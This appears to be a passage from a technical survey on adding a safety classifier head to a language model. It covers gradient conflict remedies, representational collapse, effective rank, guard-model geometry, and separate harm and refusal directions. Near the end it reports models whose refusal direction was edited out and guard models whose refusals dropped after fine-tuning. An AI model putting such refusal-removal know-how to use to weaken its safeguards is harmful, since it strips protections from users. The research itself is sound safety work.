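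Suppose that only two next tokens are plausible. The first then has probability σ(d·h), where d is the first token's vector minus the second's. The table shows how the classifier's step changes the language loss in three cases.

| d | Correct token | Language gradient | Cosine | Change in language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | first | (0, −0.24) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | first | (−0.54, 0) | 1 | −0.028 |
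| (2, 0) | second | (1.46, 0) | −1 | +0.080 |

The first-order formula predicts changes of 0, −0.029 and +0.079, so it is accurate for a step of this size. When the gradients are opposed, the joint gradient at λ = 1 is (0.92, 0). The language loss has the larger gradient, so the hidden state moves towards a lower harm score even though the text is unsafe. The harm score rises only if λ is above about 2.7.

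In all three cases the classifier's step moves the hidden state by the same distance, 0.054. The angle between the gradients affects how this movement changes the language loss, but not how far the classifier moves the features. The classifier can therefore change the backbone a great deal even when the cosine between the gradients is zero.

A cosine of zero between the two gradients does not guarantee that generation won't get worse. The first-order formula leaves out the curvature of the generation loss, which can raise that loss even when the inner product is zero. The cosine also describes only the current weights, and the gradients may no longer be orthogonal after many steps in a direction that was harmless at first.

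### Conflict between different tokens

The example moves one hidden state by itself, but in a real backbone all tokens share the same weight matrices. If a matrix W receives an input x, and δ is the gradient of the loss at its output, then the gradient for W is δxᵀ. *ResRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses the fact that the inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

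⟨δ₁x₁ᵀ, δ₂x₂ᵀ⟩ = ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ · ⟨x₁, x₂⟩

The paper applies this to the language-model head, but the algebra holds for any weight matrix, including those a classifier head shares with generation. Suppose the classifier's gradient of (−0.54, 0) arises at a token in one document, and the language gradient of (1.46, 0) at a token in another. The first factor, the inner product of these two gradients, is −0.79. If the inputs at the two tokens have an inner product of 0.5, the gradients for W conflict, with an inner product of −0.39. If the inputs are orthogonal, the classifier's step has no first-order effect on the other token through W. If their inner product is −0.5, the gradients for W have an inner product of 0.39, and the classifier's step reduces the language loss at the other token to first order.

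When both losses apply to the same token, the second factor is the squared length of x, which is positive, so gradients that conflict at the output of W also conflict in its weights. The full inner product sums such terms over every pair of tokens and every shared matrix, so a safety label on one document can raise or lower the next-token loss on an unrelated one. Many of these terms cancel in a single cosine computed for the whole model.

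### Two older remedies

Researchers proposed ways to handle conflicting losses well before anyone attached safety heads to chat models. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) considers an auxiliary loss that is useful only as far as it helps the main loss. Its rule is to include the auxiliary gradient in the shared weights' update only when its cosine with the main gradient is zero or positive. For example, if the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ², both gradients push θ upwards at θ = −20, so the auxiliary loss speeds up training. At θ = 5 they push in opposite directions, and the rule drops the auxiliary loss.

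The paper proves that a version of the rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. The proof does not establish how fast it converges, and in one of the paper's toy examples the rule was slower than using no auxiliary loss.

Du and colleagues' ImageNet test had two classifier heads on one backbone, each deciding whether an image belonged to one particular class. The cosine between the two losses' gradients was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for unrelated classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, where it was mostly negative. For the unrelated classes, plain joint training did worse than training on the main task alone. Their rule for blocking the auxiliary loss when the gradients conflict eventually recovered the single-task accuracy, but it started blocking only around step 15,000. They suggest that cosines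 estimated from small batches may be too noisy to detect harm sooner.

The better-known remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed for cases where every task matters. With two losses, each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the two gradients on the shared weights separately.
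2. If their inner product is zero or positive, add them as they are.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other's original direction.
4. Add the two results and update the weights.

For the language gradient, the subtraction is

g_LM − (⟨g_LM, g_cls⟩ / ‖g_cls‖²) g_cls

Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for language and (−1, 1) for the classifier. Their inner product is −2. The projected gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which sum to (1, 2). A step against this sum lowers both losses to first order. The plain sum, (1, 1), would lower the language loss by the same amount but leave the classifier loss unchanged.

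Yu and colleagues expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss surface is strongly curved. They don't regard conflict alone as harmful, since the plain sum of the gradients is still the correct direction for lowering the total loss.

A one-dimensional example shows why all three matter. Let one loss be 50x² and the other ½(x − 2)². At x = 1 their gradients are 100 and −1. A step on the sum with a learning rate of 0.02 moves x to −0.98, past the first loss's minimum at 0. Based on the gradients alone, the first loss should fall by 198 and the second should rise by about 2, but the first falls by about 2 and the second rises by about 4. Because of the curvature, the gradients overestimate the drop in the dominant loss by a factor of about 100 and underestimate the rise in the other by about half.

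Lowering the learning rate to 0.005 also solves this problem, and the total loss then falls steeply. PCGrad avoids the damage only because it makes no update, since each projection removes the whole gradient when the two gradients are exactly opposed. The theorem that Yu and colleagues prove in PCGrad's favour has the same limitation. It guarantees a lower total loss after one step than plain gradient descent only if the learning rate is at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature. On a quadratic loss with curvature ℓ, plain gradient descent stops making progress when the learning rate reaches 2/ℓ.

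### Is a tuned weighted sum enough?

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) argues for simply adding the losses and proves that PCGrad amounts to rescaling them. With two losses, PCGrad subtracts a multiple of g_cls from g_LM and a multiple of g_LM from g_cls, then adds the results, which gives a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the example above, (1, 2) equals 1.5 times the language gradient plus 2 times the classifier gradient, the same direction as plain joint training with λ = 4/3. For a language model with one classifier head, PCGrad in effect chooses a new λ at every step where the gradients conflict.

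The same paper proves that PCGrad can stop at more points than gradient descent on the summed loss. It stops wherever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much larger and the total loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues argue that noise between batches makes this unlikely in practice.

These proofs do not settle whether a well-chosen fixed λ does as well as one that changes at every step, and experiments on language models are mixed. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pretrained 270-million-parameter models on English and Hindi and found that PCGrad performed about as well as plain mixing of the data. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained gains with PCGrad and two related methods, applied separately to each block of weights. Across four models, average scores on the eight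 training languages were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on language-balanced batches. But the baselines did not include tuned weightings of the languages, so tuning alone might have produced part of the gain.

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the older agreement rule to language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models learn to guess a text's category, reason about the guess and then answer. A supervised loss trains the guess, and reinforcement learning trains the rest. When the two gradients conflict, *GTA* drops the supervised loss for that step. The method beat both supervised training and reinforcement learning alone on four datasets, though it differs from them in more than the conflict rule. The model writes its labels as words through its language-model head, so *GTA* does not test a separate classifier head.

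Neither PCGrad nor the rule of Du and colleagues would do much to preserve a backbone's features. Both let orthogonal gradients through unchanged, and those can change hidden states as much as any others.

### Measurements in language models

Li and colleagues measured the cosines between task gradients throughout the pretraining of two models. One had 1 billion parameters and trained on six languages. The other had 750 million and trained on six kinds of English text, such as books, news and forums. The cosine between languages seldom fell below −0.1 and was highest for closely related pairs such as English and German. The cosine between English domains was mostly positive. In both models the gradients began well aligned and became less so during training. Every task was next-token prediction through the same language-model head, so the low rate of conflict shows that different texts are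 compatible, but it can't be assumed to hold for a loss with a different output.

Fine-tuning seems to produce more conflict. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on eight languages. In Llama 3, the cosines between languages varied widely and often turned negative. In Qwen3, which started out stronger in these languages, they were mostly positive, with occasional sharp drops. Conflicts clustered in certain layers, often early or late ones.

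Their layer-by-layer measure counts a step as conflicting if any pair of languages has a negative cosine. With 28 pairs this happens easily, so the measure overstates how often any two given losses conflict, but it is still useful for comparing layers. The whole-model inner product is the sum of the layers' inner products, so mild agreement in most layers can mask strong conflict in a few. If a classifier head reads a middle layer, conflict can occur only in the layers up to that point, and a whole-model cosine could be misleading in either direction.

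*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the total weight changes from full training runs, each on mathematics, science, logic or coding alone. After supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the changes for different tasks overlapped heavily, with cosines of about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, and some pointed in opposite directions. After reinforcement learning, the cosines were around 0.00001.

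Their results also show that interference that is severe when training on one loss alone can mostly disappear when the other loss corrects it at every step. Supervised training on the four tasks one after another reduced accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 9%, while mixing the same tasks in one run raised it to 34%.

### Two answers from one image model

Unified image models are closer to the case of two heads on one backbone. Janus-Pro, for example, answers questions about images and generates images. It uses one language-model backbone for both tasks but separate output layers for text and image tokens. Two studies of Janus-Pro reached different conclusions.

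Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained image generation and question answering with next-token losses and found an average cosine of −0.13 between the two losses' gradients. They then took steps on the image-generation loss and recorded how the question-answering loss changed. The observed changes had a correlation of 0.84 with the first-order formula's predictions. This is good evidence that the gradients' inner product measures real interference in a large network, at least over one step.

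They also split the inner product into pairs of text and image tokens. About 68% of the pairs conflicted, contributing −2.68, and the other 32% helped each other, contributing +1.42. The total was about −1.27, so the helpful pairs cancelled roughly half of the conflict. Joint training scored lower than single-task training on all five benchmarks, with relative drops of between 0.8% and 5.7%. The smallest drops could be due to chance.

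Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, found that the gradients for understanding and generation did not conflict in direction. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred output over a rejected one, and measured gradients on the backbone's LoRA adapters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.0001, and it was close to zero in every layer.

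A value this small could reflect noise, because each batch was a single pair of outputs. Even gradients from two batches of the same task had an average cosine of only 0.040 for question answering and 0.006 for image generation. Dividing the cosine between tasks by the geometric mean of those two values roughly corrects for the noise and gives about −0.006, so the underlying gradients seem close to orthogonal.

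The tasks still interfered. DPO on question answering alone improved the score by 0.26 on a six-point scale, and adding the image loss with equal weight removed that gain. Rao and Rachuri attribute this to the image gradients being about 14 times as long as the question-answering gradients. In plain gradient descent, a long orthogonal gradient would not slow progress on the other loss to first order. It can when training caps or normalises the size of the whole update, as gradient clipping and the Adam optimiser do. But balancing the gradient sizes recovered at most 0.04 of the 0.26 points, and no improvement was statistically significant, so size is unlikely to be the full explanation.

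The two studies used different losses, batches and sets of trainable weights, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The sign and size of a cosine evidently depend on the training setup as well as on the pair of tasks, so a safety head would need its own measurement.

### What is known about a classification loss

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no measurement of the cosine between the gradients of a classification or reward loss and those of a language-modelling loss in the same language model.

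Whether the classifier and language gradients agree or conflict may depend largely on which text receives each loss. If the language gradient at a 4,096-dimensional hidden state pointed in a random direction, its cosine with a linear head's weight vector w would typically have a magnitude of about 0.016. In a chat model, however, whether the text is harmful is related to which word comes next. Suppose that moving a hidden state towards "unsafe" also makes a refusal more likely. The two gradients should then agree if the training text refuses, as SafeKey's careful answers to harmful queries often would. They should conflict if the generation loss trains the model to reproduce a harmful answer labelled "unsafe".

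The closest experiments use a contrastive loss, which, like a classifier loss, applies to a whole text. It trains a model to give a query and its matching document similar vectors, so that a search system can use one to find the other. *Think Then Embed* (2025) reports that adding a text-generation loss to contrastive training made the vectors worse, and that giving the contrastive loss more weight partly restored their quality. The paper conjectures that the gradients of the two losses conflict, but also suggests that last-layer hidden states may be poorly suited to making such vectors.

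Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in *ULME* where the vector should come from. The last hidden state of a query is a natural choice, but the model also uses it to predict the first token of the answer. They instead inserted four extra tokens between the query and the answer, took the vector from one, and trained another to predict a summary of the answer. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) to test generation.

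| Training | Vector quality | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, extra tokens | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Without contrastive loss | 31.2 | 76.6 | 90.1 |
| Without generation loss | 61.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 |
| All losses, no extra tokens | 58.6 | 74.5 | 87.8 |

With extra tokens, the contrastive loss lowered generation scores by only 0.1 points on each test. Without them, performance on both the generative and contrastive tasks fell, which is consistent with a conflict at the shared hidden state. A single extra token recovered most of the drop, with scores of 62.4, 76.1 and 89.4. But extra tokens also give the model more computation before it answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conflict. Liu and colleagues report no gradient cosines in their main results.

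A safety head that reads the last token of a prompt is comparable to the search vector without extra tokens. But it probably constrains that token's hidden state much less, because a yes-or-no label needs only one direction, while a search vector has to distinguish every text from every other. The 2-point drop on MMLU therefore more likely overstates than understates how much a safety head would lower the score.

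## When hidden states lose variety

A two-class loss rewards only the one direction in a hidden state that predicts the label. Enough classifier training could therefore erase distinctions that generation depends on, even if the gradients of the two losses rarely conflict. This reduction in variety is called representational collapse.

Image classifiers show its most extreme form. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They describe four changes in the last layer, which they call neural collapse:

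- The features of all training images in a class converge on one point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from their overall average and from each other.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

With two classes, the second change is trivial, because two points are always equally distant from their midpoint. The first change matters most for a safety head, since it would give later layers or heads nearly the same hidden state for all harmful texts.

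### Why a two-class head rewards collapse

The classifier's gradient at a hidden state is (p − t)w, so it pushes only along w and does not by itself remove differences in other directions. Collapse needs a second pressure, such as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that also tends to keep hidden states short. Suppose that this pressure amounts to a penalty of (κ/2)‖h‖² and that each hidden state can move freely. The two forces then balance at

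h = (t − p) w / κ

The hidden states of all unsafe examples end up at the same multiple of w, and those of all safe examples end up at a single multiple with the opposite sign. A component in any other direction would make the hidden state longer without lowering the classifier loss, so training removes it.

Some two-class tasks seem to need little variety in the hidden states. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama2-70B classified text from examples in its prompt. On some two-class tasks, reducing the hidden states to a single direction left them at least as well aligned with the label tokens as before. On a six-class task, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer.

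*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the usual conditions for full collapse: few classes, equal numbers of examples in each class, consistent labels, and training that continues well past the point of zero errors. A safety head has few classes, but its labels may be inconsistent because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and a short fine-tuning run may never reach zero errors.

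### Why next-token prediction resists it

A language-model head is a classifier too, with one class per token. Wu and Papyan trained small language models on simple children's stories. The stories used 29,233 different tokens, while the hidden states had at most 1,024 dimensions.

Full collapse, where hidden states converge on one point for each next token, is impossible here. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The hidden state after "time" is the same in all of them, so it can't depend on which token follows.

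Wu and Papyan found that the spread within each token's class shrank as models became wider and trained for longer. But their measure of spread divides by an extra factor of the squared distance between class means, so doubling the length of every hidden state would by itself cut the measure to a quarter. The class means did get longer with width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may be a change of scale. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this kind produced a spurious hundredfold trend in an earlier version of that work.

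Shares of the total variance avoid this problem. Abrahao computed them for 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, grouping the hidden states by the next token and then grouping similar tokens into ten categories.

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–11% | 4% |
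| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Neural collapse would remove the first row, which is by far the largest. Its share showed no consistent trend with model size.

Abrahao also proved that some of this spread is unavoidable. Consider a choice between two tokens, such as "he" and "she", that depends on the context. If every hidden state before this choice were identical, the model would have to give the same odds in every context. More precisely,

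D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Here D is the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, q̄ is the average probability of "he" within the pair, I is the information that the hidden state gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two token vectors. If both words are equally likely overall and R is 2, the bound becomes D ≥ I. In that case, if the hidden states carry 0.6 nats of information about the choice, D must be at least 0.6.

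The underlying inequality sets a minimum spread for hidden states along the direction that separates the two tokens. It held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao measured, but the median spread was 21 times the minimum, so hidden states could lose a lot of variety before reaching it. A model can also lower the minimum by moving its token vectors further apart.

### What to expect from joint training

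Adding the generation loss to the simplified model above changes where the hidden state settles:

h = [u(y) − ū + λ(t − p) w] / κ

where ū is the average token vector under the model's prediction. If several tokens can follow the same text, u(y) stands for the average of their vectors. The classifier contributes a term along w, while the rest still varies with what comes next. This suggests that joint training should stretch the hidden states along one direction and leave most of the variety that generation uses intact.

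This is an inference from a model in which hidden states move independently, and it covers only the last layer. Earlier layers also carry information that later tokens will need. Even in the last layer, the generation loss does little to keep hidden states distinct where the next token hardly depends on the preceding text. For example, if every response to a harmful request in the training data opens with the same words, then the label and the next token are the same for all harmful requests during that opening, and neither loss stops their hidden states from converging.

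No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction on a generative model with a safety head. The closest experiment, by He and colleagues, used RoBERTa with a masked-word loss. Its results fit the prediction, but the researchers did not measure how many dimensions the hidden states filled.

### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states fills. To compute it, arrange the hidden states in a centred matrix, as for CKA, and find the matrix's singular values, which measure the spread along each of its main directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares sᵢ. Then

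effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and if one is much larger than the others, the effective rank is near 1. For singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and the effective rank is about 3.6. For 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the effective rank is about 2.0.

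Some papers, such as *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), instead use the shares of variance, which come from the squared singular values. This gives lower numbers, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

| Singular values | Effective rank | Using variances | Effective rank without the first direction |
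|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 20, 3, 2, 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The second row is the same as the first except that one direction is stretched fivefold. Its effective rank is much lower, although the other three directions are unchanged and no variety is lost. A safety head that stretches hidden states along w would have the same effect. A test of whether joint training reduces variety should therefore remove the component along w before computing effective rank.

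The directions with the most variance are also not necessarily the most useful. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model that answered 97.0% of their multiple-choice science questions correctly. Accuracy was still 96.6% after they removed the ten highest-variance directions from its hidden states, but fell to 15.5% when they kept only those ten. They found the same pattern in five other models. Effective rank, like CKA, could therefore miss serious damage to low-variance directions.

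Effective rank also changes a great deal without a classifier. During pretraining it dropped sharply, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised it, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. Any drop during joint training should therefore be compared with the generation-only run.

The choice of text also affects the measurement. *Less is More* (2025) estimates how many dimensions neighbouring hidden states fill, which can be far fewer than the whole set fills. Fine-tuning lowered this number on held-out examples from the tuning dataset but not on other datasets. Measuring a jointly trained model only on ordinary web text might therefore miss a loss of variety in the hidden states for harmful prompts.

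### What fine-tuned classifiers forget

Collapse matters if it removes information that other tasks need. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) define it as the loss of generally useful features during fine-tuning. They rejected distance from the original hidden states as a measure, because adding a constant to every hidden state changes the distance but removes no information.

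They instead fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a two-class task like a safety head's. They then froze the backbone and trained a new linear layer on it for each of six other language tasks. Standard fine-tuning did worse on all six than their own methods. In a second test, they fine-tuned the model on three further tasks in turn and probed for review sentiment after each one. With standard fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy fell over the course of this training.

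These results show that a classifier loss can make the backbone less useful for other tasks. However, the main comparison is with gentler fine-tuning methods, so it does not establish how much pretrained information was lost. The training also did not include a generation loss, which could have helped preserve that information.

Their remedy adds a small amount of random noise z to the model's input embeddings and penalises any resulting change in the output:

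L_cls + λ_noise · KL_S(output for x, output for x + z)

KL_S is the KL divergence summed over both directions. A stricter version also limits how much the head's output can change when the hidden state changes. The noise penalty requires one extra forward pass, which increases the compute for a training step by about a third. The table shows results without the stricter limit.

| Task and model | Standard fine-tuning | With noise penalty |
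|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, RoBERTa-Large (best of ten runs) | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa-Large (best of ten runs) | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Inference in 15 languages, XLM-R Large | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| News summaries, BART | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, BART | 24.2 | 30.3 |

The gains are mostly small, and they are weak evidence about collapse. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected pretrained features to matter especially in the multilingual test, where the model trains on English and is tested on other languages. The gain there was only 0.3 points, or 0.5 with the stricter version. The method also doesn't directly reward variety, because a model that gave every input the same hidden state would incur no penalty. The penalty could preserve features by discouraging abrupt changes during training, but it could also raise scores by making the classifier less sensitive to noise.

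A follow-up, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), proposes penalising hidden states for moving away from their pretrained values, and proves that this is equivalent to fine-tuning on several hypothetical tasks at once. It also argues that training on several real tasks can prevent collapse. Next-token prediction is an unusually demanding second task, which gives some reason to expect less collapse in joint training than in classifier fine-tuning.

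### Coarse labels and finer tasks

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) tested what happens when a network learns a coarse distinction first and a finer one later. They trained one image network to tell animals from objects and another to tell odd digits from even ones. They saved copies during training and fine-tuned each to recognise the individual kinds of animal and object, or the individual digits.

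The more collapsed the saved network, the worse it did after fine-tuning. If collapse were complete, with five digits sharing one point and the other five sharing another, a classifier on frozen features could name no more than 20% of the digits correctly in the finer task. But the more collapsed networks had also trained longer on the coarse task, so the experiment does not separate collapse from other effects of long training.

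*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) argues in favor of collapse because a classifier should separate classes more accurately when the features of each class vary less relative to their distance from other classes. That is true of the classes that have moved apart, but Hui and colleagues tested distinctions within a class. Generation is much more like their test, because harmful requests about poisons and about computer viruses share a safety label but need different words in the answer.

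Two other findings suggest that the damage to a language model would be limited. The features of new images kept substantial variety even when the features of training images had nearly collapsed. In a small network with three hidden layers, the last layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. Hui and colleagues call this second result preliminary, but it implies that the layer a safety head reads from would be most at risk, even if that is a middle layer.

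### Toxicity classifiers and guard models

Hui and colleagues measure collapse by dividing the average squared distance of examples from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. This variance ratio is zero when collapse is complete. For two classes whose means are a distance d apart, it equals 4V/d², where V is the average squared distance of examples from their class mean, summed over all dimensions.

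*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses another common measure. With two classes, its formula simplifies to 2v/d², where d is the distance between the two class means and v is the variance within a class, counted only along the line between those means. If the hidden states in each class have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and the means are 10 apart, the first measure is 4 and the second is 0.02. The second would suggest near-total collapse, although almost all the variety is still there.

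Hill and colleagues trained BERT-Base, another model that fills in missing words, to label online comments as toxic or not. The task is close to a safety head's, but the training included no generation loss. Their measure fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off well above zero, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. The same happened on a language inference task and two image tasks.

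The toxicity result is less decisive than it looks. The measurement covered 168,960 numbers per comment, which matches BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states at 220 tokens. A BERT classifier usually uses the hidden state of one token, and that state could collapse while the others did not. The estimate is also noisy because, with two classes, only one direction matters, and the measurement used three random vectors to estimate the spread along it.

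Guard models provide evidence from larger networks. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) divided the distance between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts by the sum of the average spreads within the two classes. Before any further training, this score was 0.62 for LlamaGuard-3, 0.68 for Granite Guardian and 0.97 for WildGuard. These scores imply that Hui and colleagues' variance ratio was at least 2.6, 2.2 and 1.1, respectively, so the hidden states were far from collapsing to two points.

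That is informative because these models were trained specifically to recognise harm. But the measurement used only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, and the models may not have trained on any of them, so it could have missed collapse on the training data. The three models also write their verdicts as words instead of using a separate classifier head.

Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and report that Granite Guardian collapsed completely. The distance between its class means fell to exactly 0.00, as did the CKA and cosine similarity between its hidden states and the original ones, and all of its answers became unclassifiable. A failed run that output zeros would produce the same numbers, so this is poor evidence that fine-tuning merged harmful and harmless text. In LlamaGuard-3 the score fell less, to 0.47.

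In WildGuard it rose slightly, to 1.01, although the class means moved 28% closer together, so the spread within the classes must have shrunk by about 31%. Shrinking both equally does not make texts harder to distinguish, but the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts still fell from 35% to 5%.

### Repetitive output from varied hidden states

A model's output can lose variety even if its hidden states do not. *ECHO* (2026) describes this failure in preference optimisation, which includes DPO. Training sometimes shifted the final hidden states of all tokens in the same direction, in both preferred and rejected answers. The ranking loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so it barely penalised the shift. Once the shift made one token more likely than those the original model would have predicted, generation collapsed, but accuracy at ranking new answers stayed high.

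Keeping the shift from affecting the ranking loss and penalising the shift directly prevented the collapse, even with three times the original training budget. The evidence covers 17 families of base models.

Effective rank and CKA would not detect a constant shift in the hidden states, because both subtract the mean first. The classifier head's score could also stay the same, since a change in the head's bias b can cancel the shift's effect. In joint training, however, the generation loss would rise as soon as the shift made the correct tokens less likely. The KL divergence between the jointly trained model and a generation-only model would also reveal the shift.

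A classifier also reduced variety in an older image generator, but through a different mechanism. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to make images and a second network, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. The auxiliary-classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, gives the discriminator a second head that predicts each image's class. The generator's loss is lower when this head predicts the intended class, so training favours typical, easily recognised images. As a result, images within a class tended to become too similar.

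The AC-GAN's classifier shares a backbone with the discriminator, while the generator is a separate network. The classifier's gradient reaches the generator only through the generated images, and it trains the generator to change them. A jointly trained safety head instead shares the generator's own backbone and learns to label fixed text. The AC-GAN is therefore better evidence of what can happen when developers train a model to improve its classifier score than of what a detection loss does.

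## What happens to the model's internal representation of harm

Hidden states can keep their variety and still represent harm differently after joint training. Researchers usually study this with concept directions, which are directions in hidden-state space along which a property such as harmfulness varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts:

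r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

A prompt's harm score is the dot product of its hidden state with r. A zero-initialised safety head's first update is also in the direction of r if the classes are balanced, so the head's training starts from whatever harm direction the backbone already has.

The harm direction exists even before safety training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions in 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The average AUROC was 0.982, meaning that a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Four of the 12 were base models, with no chat or safety training, and no model scored below 0.970. At a practical threshold, where 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, the directions caught only 80% of harmful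 ones.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction fitted this way could represent either the harm in a request or the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful prompts that a model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's representations of accepted harmful prompts were closer to those of other harmful prompts. At the last token of the whole input, after the chat template's closing markers, they were closer to those of harmless prompts that the model accepts. The representation at the first position therefore seems to reflect harm, while the one at the second seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

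In Llama 2, the harm direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine of only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence of two separate concepts than it seems, because two directions can both detect harm and still be far apart. Llorente-Saguer fitted pairs of directions to the same labels at the same layer, changing mainly how the token positions were combined. The directions in each pair were 73° apart on average (a cosine of about 0.3), yet each still detected harm well in the other's hidden states.

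Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, is a better test. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether an instruction could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". When the instruction was harmless, adding the harm direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

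The second half of that conclusion is less certain, because "No" is also a refusal-like word. In their bomb-making example, the refusal direction also produced "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly". If the direction only makes such words more likely, the test could not detect a change in judgement. Zhao and colleagues accepted in a later discussion that the direction may work in this shallow way.

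Four of Llorente-Saguer's models provide separate support. They were chat models whose weights other developers had edited to remove the refusal direction, and their AUROC for harm stayed within 0.003 of the unedited versions'.

This makes the choice of token important for a safety head. A head that reads the last token of the input may learn to detect an upcoming refusal. It would then miss the most important cases, which are harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

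### One harm direction or several

The single label "unsafe" covers many kinds of harm. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports a cosine similarity near zero between the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use in most layers of two language models. Directions computed from two halves of the data for the same risk had cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.87, so noise does not explain the near-zero similarity.

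Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of harm in three chat models. They computed a harm direction for each category from 100 pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording, such as a plan to grow cannabis indoors and one to grow tomatoes. They then subtracted the part along a general harm direction. Steering with the remainder still made models judge harmless instructions harmful, most strongly for hate and adult content. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

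The effects on refusal differed from those on harm judgements. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remaining hate direction raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The remaining illegal-activity direction raised judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Harm and refusal therefore always coincided in their data, so their directions could contain some of each.

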